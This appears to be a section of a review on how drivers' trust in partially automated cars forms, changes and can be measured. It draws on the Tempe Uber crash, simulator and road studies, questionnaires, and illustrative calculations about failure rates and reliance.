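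Hoff and Bashir's model, which driving researchers cite often, has a related weakness. In the breakdown that Pak and Rovira reproduce, 31 of its 127 studies concerned combat identification aids, nine concerned collision warnings and seven concerned route planning. Pak and Rovira add that consumer automation usually doesn't need continuous, intense monitoring or have severe consequences. Partial driving automation is an exception on both counts, yet its users are prepared as consumers rather than as operators.

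### The Tempe crash and the case for training

If ordinary drivers lack preparation, training is the obvious remedy. In *What Do We Tell the Drivers?*, Casner and Hutchins (2019) argue for minimum training standards for drivers of partially automated cars. They warn that the car industry pays too little attention to educating its customers, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *What Autopilot Training Can Teach Carmakers and Drivers*. Airlines learned the importance of educating users after automation began to appear in cockpits in the 1970s. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *New Paper Explores Why We Should Train Drivers* (2019) argues that crashes could still happen if people are not properly trained.

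Crashes can also happen when the operator has been trained. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how Uber had prepared the operator in the driver's seat. The course lasted three weeks. Trainees studied the system's limitations, practised on a closed course with motorised dummies representing pedestrians, including jaywalkers, and had to pass written and driving tests. A mentor then accompanied them on public roads. Uber told operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake. This operator had completed the same route 73 times with the automation on.

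That night, a television show streamed on her phone for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward where she had put the phone. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the crash happened one lap later. Six seconds before the impact, she looked down again for five seconds. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding and prevent the crash.

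She could take over quickly when alerted. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. To avoid the crash, she needed to notice a problem without being prompted. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and other, and after each change it no longer used the woman's earlier positions. It sounded an alert only about 0.2 seconds before impact.

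Uber intended its system to reach Level 4 eventually, and had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the system was in use, so the crash doesn't show how often Level 2 cars miss pedestrians. But the operator, like a Level 2 driver, had to watch the road constantly and step in without being asked. The NTSB concluded that neither her experience nor her knowledge of the system was a factor, and described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. It had also found inattention and overreliance among the probable causes of Level 2 crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018.

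Training does not guarantee that a supervisor will watch. The Tempe crash does not prove that training is useless, because the operator might have watched even less without it, and because a crash investigation does not count the collisions that other trained operators prevented. Correa-Jullian and colleagues state that everyday users are more exposed to miscalibrated trust than trained safety drivers are. That is plausible, but their experiment did not compare the two. A direct test would have trained operators and ordinary owners supervise the same car on the same roads, under the same rules about phones. The flight simulations described earlier are closer to such a test than the Tempe crash is, and experienced pilots missed failures in them too.

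Uber instructed its operators better than it supervised them. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers checked the videos infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible infraction. They identified 18 operators who had broken the phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine of them. The operator in the crash had no reprimands and had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. That autumn, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. After the crash it restored the second person, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. The NTSB judged that these changes began to address the problem.

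Private drivers have no manager, but in one respect the driver of a 2022 Mach-E has closer supervision than Uber's operator did, because the car alerts a driver who looks away from the road for five seconds. Such an alert would have interrupted the operator's 26.5-second look away, but it would have done little to shorten the last one, which lasted about five seconds.

The woman who died had not agreed to rely on the automation. Lee and See define trust by the goals and vulnerability of the person who trusts, and the worst result in the simulated dairy was spoilt milk. Real ships, aircraft and chemical plants can also kill outsiders, but the organisations that run them and their regulators help decide how much of that risk is acceptable. A private driver decides alone how much risk to impose on everyone nearby each time they look away from the road. A belted driver in a heavy car could judge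 their own danger correctly and still watch the road too little to keep a pedestrian safe.

### A loop revised for drivers

*Trust in automated vehicles* keeps Lee and See's feedback loop but changes its inputs. It first criticizes Hoff and Bashir's distinction between situational and learned trust, which researchers interpret differently or ignore. The paper proposes a simpler division between expectations and calibration. In this framework, expectations cover everything a driver brings to the first trip, including personality, news reports and what friends have said, while calibration covers everything that comes from using the particular system.

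The driver's first decision to rely on the car is based only on expectations, while each later one is based on a mental model revised by experience of the car's behaviour. Separating expectations from experience makes particular sense for private motorists because their expectations can come from many places. Researchers in the pump experiments could control what participants were first told, but a car buyer may already have beliefs from an advertisement, a crash report or a relative.

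The paper also argues that researchers should measure experience by the number of distinct situations in which a driver has seen the system perform, rather than by time or distance. For example, a driver who has covered 10,000 miles on the same dry motorway commute has driven more than twelve times as far as one whose 800 miles included heavy rain, low sun, roadworks, worn markings and a stationary queue. But the commuter has seen the system perform in so few situations that, by the paper's measure, they are close to a beginner.

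This is a better measure in principle, but the paper acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on when a situation starts and ends for a driver, or when two situations are alike. Roadworks at night in the rain could count as one situation or three. Until researchers settle on a list of situations, two teams could watch the same drive and report different amounts of experience.

The last addition is **perceived behavioural control over automation**, the driver's expectation that the system will operate the car and that the driver can regain control if necessary. The idea comes from Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, a general account of how attitudes lead to actions. Lee and See used that theory to connect trust with reliance but, according to the paper, left out perceived behavioural control.

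The loop in the operator models includes self-confidence, but in the operator studies that meant confidence in doing the task by hand. Someone who has driven for thirty years might rate their own steering at 9 out of 10 and still not know whether they could take over from a failing system in a second and a half.

*Trust in automated vehicles* hypothesizes that perceived control and experience of recovering from errors improve calibration, but they could instead worsen it. In Correa-Jullian and colleagues' study, 90 percent of participants agreed at least slightly, before trying the simulator, that they trusted their capacity to resume control. Such confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust in the car, and a driver who feels sure of catching any error has less reason to look for one.

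### Old structure, new terms

The structure of the operator models still fits ordinary drivers fairly well. Trust influences reliance, reliance determines what the driver can observe, and those observations change trust. Drivers' trust probably has inertia too, but Lee and Moray's figure of 0.570 describes what remains of trust after six minutes in a dairy. Researchers would have to estimate a new figure for drivers over a more suitable interval, perhaps from one situation to the next.

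Other parts need terms that the original equations do not have. One is detection, because Lee and Moray's equation treats every fault as noticed. A simple fix is to multiply the fault, F, by a new term that equals 1 if the driver notices it and 0 if not. With the dairy's numbers, used purely for illustration, the largest fault lowers trust from 9.11 to 6.15 in drivers who notice it and leaves it at 9.11 in those who don't. If a third of drivers notice, roughly the detection rate that Parasuraman and colleagues found with constant automation, average trust falls to 8.12, although no individual driver would have that level of trust.

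A model also needs a separate trust value for each function and type of situation, so that a thousand miles of smooth lane centering can raise a driver's trust in the steering without raising trust in the response to stopped cars.

Lee and Moray's A represents reliance as a single share of the work. A model of Level 2 driving also has to split reliance into two variables, one for steering and one for watching, because the driver is allowed to leave the steering to the car but must keep watching. The equation for watching would have to include influences that hardly mattered in the dairy, such as the pull of the phone and the alerts from the camera. Harm to other people should be part of the standard researchers use to judge how much watching is enough, rather than part of this equation, because drivers may give such harm little weight when they decide where to look.

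## How drivers' trust changes with experience

People have opinions about a car's automation before they use it, and a single drive can change those opinions considerably. Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues (2018), in *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars*, measured the change in real cars on public roads. Their 106 participants worked for the Dutch infrastructure ministry, and none had even been a passenger in a Level 2 car. Each drove for about 20 minutes on a motorway, an urban road and a rural road, in 2016 models from Tesla, Mercedes and Volvo. Before the drive, straight after it and two weeks later, they rated from 1 to 5 how far they trusted such a car to handle 12 situations without their taking over. Their average ratings changed most clearly in these seven:

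| Situation | Before | After | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following traffic within a lane | 4.21 | 4.62 | 4.43 |
| Vehicle ahead brakes hard | 3.49 | 4.04 | 3.87 |
| Motorway curve | 3.63 | 2.81 | 2.52 |
| Lane ends and the car must merge | 2.93 | 2.23 | 2.24 |
| Deer crosses the motorway | 2.69 | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Driving at night | 3.61 | 3.28 | 3.26 |
| Heavy rain | 2.96 | 2.57 | 2.71 |

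Average trust across these situations fell by only a quarter of a point, but the drivers learned to trust the car more in traffic and less in curves, where most of them had felt it stray out of its lane. Their trust became more specific, in the sense introduced earlier.

Drivers' trust in the car's response to a deer fell by half a point, although none of them came across one. Walker and colleagues conclude that experience improves judgement even about situations drivers have not encountered. They may be right, but the drivers also heard a presentation on partial automation at the start of the event, and an expert sat beside each of them and explained the system. The study had no comparison group that heard the explanations without driving, so the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell how much the driving itself contributed.

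Two of the seven changes are also weaker evidence of calibration than the others. The drop in trust for heavy rain was not significant in the study's overall test for a difference between the three ratings (p = 0.039, against a threshold of 0.004). The drop for night driving was significant, but Walker and colleagues did not measure how well the cars drove at night, so the lower trust may or may not have been more accurate.

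Drivers' higher trust in the car's response to hard braking could mislead them. After watching the automation handle a few vehicles that were moving when the sensors first detected them and then braked hard, a driver could easily assume that it will also handle a car that has been stationary all along. The Mach-E's cruise control ignores such cars when it is running above 65 mph.

### The first few hours

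Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in the Level 1 study mentioned earlier, *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, had 15 new users of adaptive cruise control drive the same route ten times over two months. Trust rose steeply after the first drive, levelled off after the fifth and did not decline in the remaining drives. By the end of the fifth drive, each driver had covered 185 km in about three and a half hours.

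The rise in trust followed the power law of learning, in which early practice brings large changes and later practice brings ever smaller ones, so most of the change happens before the driver has seen much of the system. In an invented example, a driver's trust is 2 points below its final level after one drive, and this gap is inversely proportional to the number of drives. The gap is then 1 point after two drives, half a point after four and 0.2 points after ten.

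That can do harm if the first few drives don't represent later ones. These drivers repeated one route and, as noted earlier, tended to forget the limits they never encountered on it. They may therefore have known less about the system's weaknesses when their trust was most settled than on the day they read the manual. Beggiato and colleagues recommend reminding drivers of the limits periodically.

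By contrast, Walker and colleagues' participants still gave the deer a low rating after two weeks. Two weeks may be too short for people to forget such knowledge, or they may remember an expert's explanation longer than a page in a manual.

Drivers can also learn behavior from one system that is correct there but dangerous with another. In *Acceptance and Trust* (2023), people tried Mercedes' Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in real traffic for the first time, and their trust rose substantially. When they then used the same car's Level 2 system, which they had to supervise, they neglected the driving task and let go of the wheel until a warning prompted them to hold it again.

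Researchers do not yet know how often drivers' trust in one of a car's functions carries over to another. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) lists this as an open question, especially for cars that both drive and give advice. Good advice might raise drivers' trust in the driving, even though it is not evidence that the car drives well. The paper suggests varying the quality of the advice and of the driving separately, then observing what drivers delegate and how closely they monitor it.

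### What failures do to trust

Most experiments on automation failure use simulators and Level 3 systems. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 people with little or no experience of automated driving through three motorway drives of about 15 minutes each. Participants could watch YouTube on a tablet while the system drove, but remained responsible for safety. Eight times per drive, they rated their current trust from 1 to 7.

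The first drive was sunny and uneventful. In the second, the researchers added heavy rain, poor visibility and four slight swerves towards the lane marking, and told participants that half their payment depended on how well they drove. (Everyone received full payment in the end.)

| Average per drive | Low risk | High risk | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 | 1.78 |
| Manual takeovers | 1.32 | 3.32 | 1.13 |
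| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% | 0.72 |

All three differences are substantial when measured in standard deviations. Trust and behaviour changed together, as Lee and See's loop predicts. But the design can't separate the effects of the rain, the swerves and the money, and everyone did the low-risk drive first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order reduced the differences they found, because trust usually grows with use.

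The third drive contained real failures. The car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the drive. Trust fell at once. The researchers could follow recovery in the early-failure group, where trust was already rising ten seconds after the second swerve ended and eventually recovered fully. Participants looked at the road more after the first failure, then went back to the video just as quickly.

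Early and late failures reduced trust by similar amounts, 31 and 35 percent on average. Earlier researchers had disagreed about which kind is worse, and this result does not quite settle the question. Each group had 20 people and their answers varied widely, so a late failure could reduce trust by anywhere from about 12 percentage points less to about 19 points more than an early one.

Ebinger and colleagues read the fall and recovery as a sign of good calibration, since trust followed the system's performance from moment to moment. But the recovery may also be a sign of poor calibration. Twice in a quarter of an hour, the car spent 20 seconds in the wrong lane, which is around 700 metres at motorway speed, and nobody repaired the system or explained the cause. A sensible driver would expect it to happen again and would trust the car less than before, even while it was driving well. Full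 recovery within minutes suggests that participants judged the car by its current driving and gave too little weight to its recent errors.

At Level 2, going back to the video would be misuse however well the car was driving.

*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* proposes that researchers studying how trust recovers after a bad manoeuvre look at which tasks the driver later hands over to the car, as well as at immediate reactions. Immediate reactions alone could mislead, because a car that talks to its driver might restore goodwill before its driving has improved.

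### Requests, malfunctions and warnings in advance

A failure differs from a take-over request, in which a Level 3 system reaches a known limit and hands control back to the driver. Two further simulator experiments examined both events, again at Level 3. In the first, with 31 participants, average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06 on a seven-point scale after a malfunction and returned to 5.74 after the next overtaking manoeuvre. By the end of the automated drive, people who had experienced the malfunction trusted the system about as much as people who had not. A first take-over request also briefly lowered trust. After a second one, trust declined and did not recover in the short time that remained.

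The second experiment, with 47 participants, tested whether a warning would help. Some participants learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors, and practised the emergency stop that would follow. Among the 12 informed people who experienced the malfunction, trust barely changed, from 5.75 to 5.67. Among 11 uninformed people, it dropped from 5.60 to 5.13 before recovering. The dip was statistically significant only in the uninformed group, where it was large (a partial eta squared of 0.36, on a scale from 0 to 1). But the researchers tested each group separately and did not test whether the two dips differed. Groups this small could hardly have shown a difference.

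The information did not lower trust at the outset either, which is encouraging for carmakers who fear that honesty about weaknesses will put buyers off. The implications for safety are less clear, because steady trust after a failure is good only if the driver trusted the car the right amount beforehand. The car in these experiments also announced its malfunction and stopped at the side of the road, whereas a Level 2 car may do neither.

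How drivers' trust changes also depends on their initial trust. In *From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025), 26 students experienced four take-over requests in a Level 3 simulator. The researchers split them into two groups at the median of their trust after a short practice. Trust then changed differently in the two groups (partial eta squared 0.32), and in the group with lower initial trust it rose after the first request and again after the second.

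Part of this change may be a statistical artefact called regression to the mean. Ratings vary somewhat by chance, so people who happen to answer low on the day they are sorted will tend to answer higher next time, whatever the car does. This would produce one jump at the next rating but would not easily explain a further rise after that, so some of the change is probably real. Even a real rise doesn't show that anyone's trust became more accurate, since sceptics would also become more trusting if they were slowly becoming complacent.

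### After weeks and months

Much less is known about how trust changes after the first few hours. *Understanding trust calibration in automated driving* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) measured trust in two simulator experiments with take-over requests, so its results also apply most directly to Level 3. Trust rose during the session. Four months later it had dropped, but it was still higher than before the experiment.

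This result comes from a simulator session followed by a long gap, so it is better evidence of how an impression fades when nothing renews it than of how trust changes over four months of use. Such fading would fit Gao and Lee's model, in which belief drifts back towards its starting point without new information. Walker and colleagues' results may show the same pattern. Two weeks after the drive, trust in lane keeping and following traffic had fallen from 4.62 to 4.43, which was no longer reliably higher than the 4.21 from before the drive.

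Trust may not decline among regular users. Beggiato and colleagues' drivers used their system for two months, and their trust did not fall. *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* surveyed drivers of such cars online. They rated their trust in the car's control of speed and distance at 4.41 out of 5 and said they monitored the automation most of the time, with an average of 4.34. The sample presumably underrepresents people who tried the automation and gave it up. The monitoring score is also self-reported, and drivers could become more distracted over weeks of use while their trust ratings stay level.

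### Why a clean record misleads

A hundred BlueCruise trips without a failure can prove little about how reliable the system is, although a driver who has made them will naturally feel that it has proved itself. The following illustration shows how little, using numbers that do not describe any actual car.

Suppose the system fails on a fixed proportion p of trips, and that one trip's outcome does not affect the next. The chance of n clean trips in a row is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent:

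(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, is approximately 3/n.

After 100 trips without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 percent per trip. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the driver cannot rule out three failures in the next hundred trips from that record alone. For a commuter who makes 500 trips in a year without a failure, the bound falls to 0.6 percent, which still allows three failures in the following year.

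Even this is too generous, because it assumes that the trips are comparable. If the driver has never come up behind a stopped car, n is zero for that situation, and the record gives no evidence of how the system will handle it. After two successful encounters, the bound is still 78 percent. This is a reason to count situations instead of miles, as *Trust in automated vehicles* recommends. A software update can also make earlier trips less comparable, because part of the record then comes from software the car no longer runs.

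A driver's record of past trips also includes only the failures the driver noticed. Participants in Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulation noticed a third of failures when the automation's reliability was constant. If drivers do the same, 100 trips without a noticed failure are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 9 percent per trip.

Better automation makes the problem worse. Compare two invented systems:

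| | Fails on 1 trip in 20 | Fails on 1 trip in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 100 clean trips | 0.6% | 95% |
| Trips needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure | 59 | About 6,000 |

Nearly everyone who drives the first car will soon see it fail. A commuter would need to drive the second car for 12 years to be reasonably sure of seeing even one failure. After 100 trips, 95 percent of its drivers have seen no failures, and most of the rest have seen one, which is 20 times the true rate. Hardly anyone can therefore judge the failure rate accurately from their own experience, and trust that levels off after five drives will have settled long before drivers have enough evidence.

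*Trust in automated vehicles* predicts that drivers' misconceptions will increase as systems become more reliable and work in more places, leading drivers to underestimate the likelihood and consequences of a failure. *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that reliability promotes trust but may impair monitoring.

The less reliable car is not necessarily safer, however. If its drivers catch 99 percent of its failures, one trip in 2,000 still ends in a failure that nobody handles. Drivers of the second car would do no worse even if they never watched the road. To be safer than those drivers, drivers of the first car would have to catch more than 99 percent of failures, which would be difficult for anyone. But this holds only if the second car's failures are no more severe, and its drivers would be much safer if they did watch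 the road.

### A model of trust from second to second

Lee and Moray's equation works in six-minute steps, but researchers have since built models that work at the pace of driving. *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2025) presents a model that predicts when a particular driver will switch automation on or off. The model is hybrid because it combines continuously varying mental states with this on-or-off choice. Many earlier models either averaged reliance into a percentage or reduced trust to a few discrete levels.

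The model's only input is d, the difficulty of the road, which is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. Its three states are trust (T), perceived risk (R) and mental workload (W), each on a scale from 0 to 1. Every second, trust changes according to this rule:

T(k+1) = a T(k) + b d(k) + c

Here k is the time in seconds. The number a is inertia, the share of current trust that carries over to the next second. The effect of a difficult road is b, and a and c together determine the level at which trust settles. Risk and workload follow rules of the same form, with their own values of a, b and c.

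The output is reliance. The model predicts that automation will be on if at least one of these conditions holds, and off otherwise:

- Trust is above the driver's trust threshold.
- Perceived risk is below the driver's risk threshold.
- Workload is above the driver's workload threshold.

Three numbers for each state and three thresholds make 12 parameters, which Jeevanandam and Jain estimate separately for every driver.

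A hypothetical driver has a = 0.98, b = −0.006, c = 0.014 and a trust threshold of 0.60, and the driver's risk and workload never meet their conditions. On an easy road, trust settles at 0.70 and the automation stays on. In a construction zone, trust drifts towards 0.40, falling below 0.60 after 21 seconds, when the model predicts that the driver will take over. If the zone lasts a minute, trust falls to 0.49. It then takes 37 seconds on the clear road to rise above 0.60, when the driver switches the automation back on. Another driver with the same trust but a risk threshold that is never exceeded would leave it on throughout.

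To estimate the parameters, Jeevanandam and Jain recruited 16 people aged 19 to 31 to drive through a simulated city with construction zones. Participants could turn the automation on or off as they liked. The simulation paused at some junctions so that they could rate their trust, their workload and the risk of an accident from 0 to 100. A computer first searched for the values of a, b and c that best reproduced the ratings, then for the thresholds that best reproduced the switching. The researchers describe the car as Level 3, but they told participants to pay attention and always be ready to take control, which is closer to a Level 2 driver's duty.

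For 9 of the 16 participants, the typical error in all three states was at most 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1. For 13, the model was right more than 80 percent of the time about whether the automation was on. Seven met both standards. The second figure makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because for three of the 13 no state ever crossed a threshold. The model therefore predicted that they would never change the setting, and that prediction is usually right for people who seldom change it.

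In the fitted models, difficult roads generally lowered trust and raised perceived risk and workload. Perceived risk tended to change fastest and trust slowest, with a close to 1 for trust. Lee and Moray's 0.570 over six minutes would correspond to about 0.998 per second. Predicted switching usually depended on trust, perceived risk or both. Workload mattered for only one participant, perhaps because nobody had a second task.

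Jeevanandam and Jain also tested whether the model could predict behavior, which is harder than fitting it. For the seven participants the model had described well, they estimated the parameters from the first half of the drive and tried to predict the second. For Participant 03, the model correctly predicted all three takeovers from about five minutes of earlier driving. Its accuracy on reliance exceeded 80 percent for four of the seven, but was only 41 and 36 percent for two others, worse than a coin toss. Its predictions of mental states stayed within the 0.1 limit throughout for only one participant. One reason for the poor predictions is that some participants' ratings barely changed in the first half, so the model could not learn from them how those participants would respond later.

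The researchers hope that cars could use such models to adapt to individuals, for example by giving a very trusting driver more time to respond to a take-over request. That could help at Level 3, but the model leaves out most of what matters when the driver must supervise. The automation in the experiment never made a mistake, so the equation has no term for failures. It also doesn't represent what the system can do, so it can't show whether a predicted trust level, such as 0.49, is too high.

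Jeevanandam and Jain's model also assumes that trust changes in the same way whether the automation is on or off, although Lee and See's loop depends on drivers learning from watching the automation work. Jeevanandam and Jain plan to relax this assumption. The model's treatment of reliance is a greater obstacle at Level 2, because it predicts only whether the automation is on or off. Its prediction is therefore the same for a driver who is watching the road and one who is reading messages.

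## Measuring trust and over-trust

A car can log when its driver switches BlueCruise on or off, but the log is weak evidence of trust, because tired drivers may rely on automation they distrust. Researchers therefore ask drivers what they think of the automation, or try to infer their trust from where they look, how much they sweat and when they take over. All of these measures are also affected by things other than trust. To identify over-trust, researchers also need to know what the car could have handled.

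### Questionnaires and single ratings

The best-known trust questionnaire comes from a 1998 US Air Force report by Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it in a journal two years later. Respondents rate 12 statements about "the system" from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, including "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven include "I am confident in the system" and a statement about being familiar with it.

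To get a single score, researchers reverse the answers to the five distrust statements by subtracting each from 8, then average all 12 answers. Suppose a driver answers 2 to each distrust statement and 5 to each of the other seven. The 2s become 6s, and the score is (5 × 6 + 7 × 5) / 12, or about 5.4.

The familiarity statement counts toward the trust score, so a driver whose familiarity rises from 1 to 7 gains half a point of "trust" even if no other answer changes. *Trust in automated vehicles* reports that Beggiato and colleagues gave this questionnaire to their new users of adaptive cruise control, so part of the steep early rise in trust may only have been growing familiarity.

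Some of the wording also suits people better than cars. A driver who knows that the cruise control does not respond to stopped cars may still rate it as neither deceptive nor underhanded, and both answers raise the trust score. Expert reviewers for George Mason University's database of human-robot interaction scales (2025) say that the word groups used to develop the questionnaire seem to match those for trust between humans. They also criticise the statistical analysis behind it as non-standard.

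The original questionnaire also skews answers towards the positive end, as Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (2019). An average of 5 out of 7 is therefore poor evidence that drivers trust a car in any absolute sense. Comparing two groups' answers to the same questionnaire is safer, provided the skew affects both equally.

Driving researchers have good reason to change the questionnaire's wording, since "the system" could mean the lane centering, the cruise control or both. But according to *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), altering parts of a validated survey can easily undo its validation. Using the questionnaire unaltered in a new field is risky too. Aeschbach, von Felten and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers who study trust in AI often have to borrow questionnaires that haven't been validated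 for AI, and this is the one they borrow most.

A general trust score can't show specificity, because it combines situations the car handled well, such as a bend, with ones it handled badly, such as a stopped car it ignored. Holthausen and colleagues' 2020 Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving measures trust in one situation at a time. Its six statements cover whether the driver trusted the automation there, whether it reacted appropriately, whether it made an unsafe judgement, how risky the situation was, whether the driver would have done better, and whether the car drove well enough for the driver to do something else, such as reading. At Level 2, agreement with the last statement is a warning sign in any situation. Drivers can rate only situations they noticed, so someone who was reading a message and missed the car drifting over a lane line can't rate that drift.

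Even six statements are too many to answer every two minutes, so it was reasonable for Ebinger and colleagues to repeat a single rating throughout each drive. Asking for a single rating only once is harder to defend. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) had 34 people drive a Level 3 simulator through roadworks and a traffic jam, with control passing back and forth between car and driver, but asked for only one trust rating, from 1 to 7, at the end. That rating cannot show whether trust fell in the roadworks and recovered in the jam. *Trust in automated vehicles* recommends using one-item measures only where researchers have no alternative, and then backing up the findings with follow-up studies.

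### Eyes, skin and take-overs

Cameras can track a driver's eyes without interrupting the drive. If people check a machine more often when they distrust it, frequent looks at the road should indicate low trust. Hergeth and colleagues' 2016 study, described earlier, found a negative correlation between trust and monitoring in 35 people who worked on a visually demanding task while a highly automated car drove. Monitoring also fell as trust rose over the session. However, *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* describes empirical findings on the link as scarce.

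Gaze could reflect trust in Hergeth's study because participants were allowed to look away from the road. A Level 2 driver is required to watch the road and might do so only to avoid the attention alert, so the more effective the alert is, the less we can infer about trust from the driver's gaze.

Looks away from the road are ambiguous too. *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust* (2025) found that people with higher trust looked more often and for longer at displays inside the car, especially a tablet. Whether this is neglect depends on what the display shows. The tablet in Cai and colleagues' simulator showed the speed limit, upcoming roadworks and how well the car could perceive its surroundings, and participants had no unrelated task. The share of time they spent looking at it was about 60 percent higher in automated than in manual driving, while the share they spent looking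 outside did not differ reliably. Some of those looks at the tablet were probably attempts to supervise the car, so a researcher who counted every look away from the windscreen as trust would have misclassified them.

Drivers can't easily control their skin conductance, which rises with arousal. Sweat makes the skin a better conductor, so electrodes on the hand can detect arousal within seconds. Wang (2018), in *Gaze behavior, skin conductance, and trust in automation*, put some people in a simulated car that drove perfectly and others in one that drove poorly, and asked them to rate their trust after every phase of the drive. Wang predicted that people who trusted the car more would look at the road less and have lower skin conductance. Walker, Wang and colleagues, in *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*, tested whether gaze and skin conductance together measure trust better than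 gaze alone.

Combining gaze tracking and skin conductance makes sense because they fail in different ways. A bored driver may stare at the road with dry hands, and a driver arguing on the phone may sweat while trusting the car completely. But neither measure shows what the driver is reacting to. For example, a lorry drifting towards the car can frighten a driver who has no doubts about the lane centering.

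A driver who trusts the car has less reason to take the wheel, so use and take-over choices are evidence of trust, but they also depend on other things. In the high-risk drive of Ebinger and colleagues' experiment, take-overs rose as trust fell, but drivers also believed that half of their pay was at stake. The higher cost of a mistake may have made them take over more often at any given level of trust. Drivers also take over to leave the motorway or to let someone merge. And a driver who does nothing while the car heads for a barrier may trust it or may not have seen the barrier.

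### Why a high score is not over-trust

A driver who scores 6 out of 7 on a trust questionnaire may trust the car too much, too little or the right amount, depending on how capable the car is. Researchers can calculate over-trust by subtracting capability from trust only if they measure both on comparable scales. Few driving studies measure capability at all, let alone on such a scale.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, came closer than most to measuring trust against reliability, though their task did not involve driving. Ten participants watched aircraft and other targets on a map and accepted or rejected an automated agent's alarms. The researchers set the agent to be right 50, 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, then calculated its actual reliability from the logs. After every six decisions, participants filled in a trust questionnaire, which the researchers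 converted to a 100-point scale. They then had trust and reliability scores for the same period, and they trained a model to recognise over-trust and under-trust from eye movements.

The two scales still measure different things. One common conversion turns an average answer of 5.2 out of 7 into 70 out of 100. But a score of 70 on the questionnaire doesn't necessarily mean expecting 70 correct alarms in 100, so a participant who scores 70 may not be calibrated to an agent that is right 70 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues also told participants the reliability level before each session, which may have anchored their answers. They had ratings only after every sixth decision and filled the gaps using a model of how trust changes, so the eye-movement model was trained partly on estimates of trust.

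Researchers can get comparable numbers more simply by asking drivers for a forecast. They could ask a Mach-E driver, "If you came up behind 100 stopped cars at 70 mph, for how many would the cruise control slow down?" Under Ford's 65 mph rule the right answer is none, so a driver who says 95 has overestimated the system by 95 cars. Forecasts leave out the feeling that Lee and See consider central to trust, and people are often poor at giving percentages. But unlike a trust rating of 6 out of 7, a forecast can be checked against what the car does.

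### Scoring reliance by situation

Reliance is easier than trust to compare with the car's capability, because researchers can count both in the same situations. But they must keep separate counts for situations the car can handle and situations it can't.

For example, a driver might meet 100 situations, 90 of which the system can handle. Relying on the system here means leaving the steering and braking to it without stepping in or getting ready to. The driver relies on it in 88 of the 90 situations it can handle and 8 of the 10 it can't.

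| | System can handle it | System cannot handle it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver relies on it | 88 | 8 | 96 |
| Driver steps in or prepares to | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The driver relied on the system in 80 percent of the situations in which it would fail. A researcher who compared only totals would miss this, because the driver relied on the system 96 times and it was capable 90 times, which looks close to well calibrated.

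Counting correct decisions doesn't reveal the problem either. The driver was right to rely on the car 88 times and right to step in twice, so 90 of the 100 decisions were correct. A driver who never stepped in would also have made 90 correct decisions.

Resolution is more informative. The driver relied on the system in 97.8 percent of the situations that it could handle and 80 percent of those that it couldn't, a difference of about 18 percentage points. A perfect supervisor would score 100 on this measure and the sleeper 0. Two further invented drivers show how badly the totals can mislead:

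| | Relied when the system could cope | Relied when it could not | Total reliance | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A (above) | 88 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 96 | 18 points |
| Driver B | 80 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90 | −11 points |
| Driver C | 84 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 85 | 83 points |

Driver B's overall amount of reliance matches the system's capability exactly, but B relied on the car in every dangerous situation and stepped in only when there was no need. Driver C's total is five too low, but C is by far the safest of the three.

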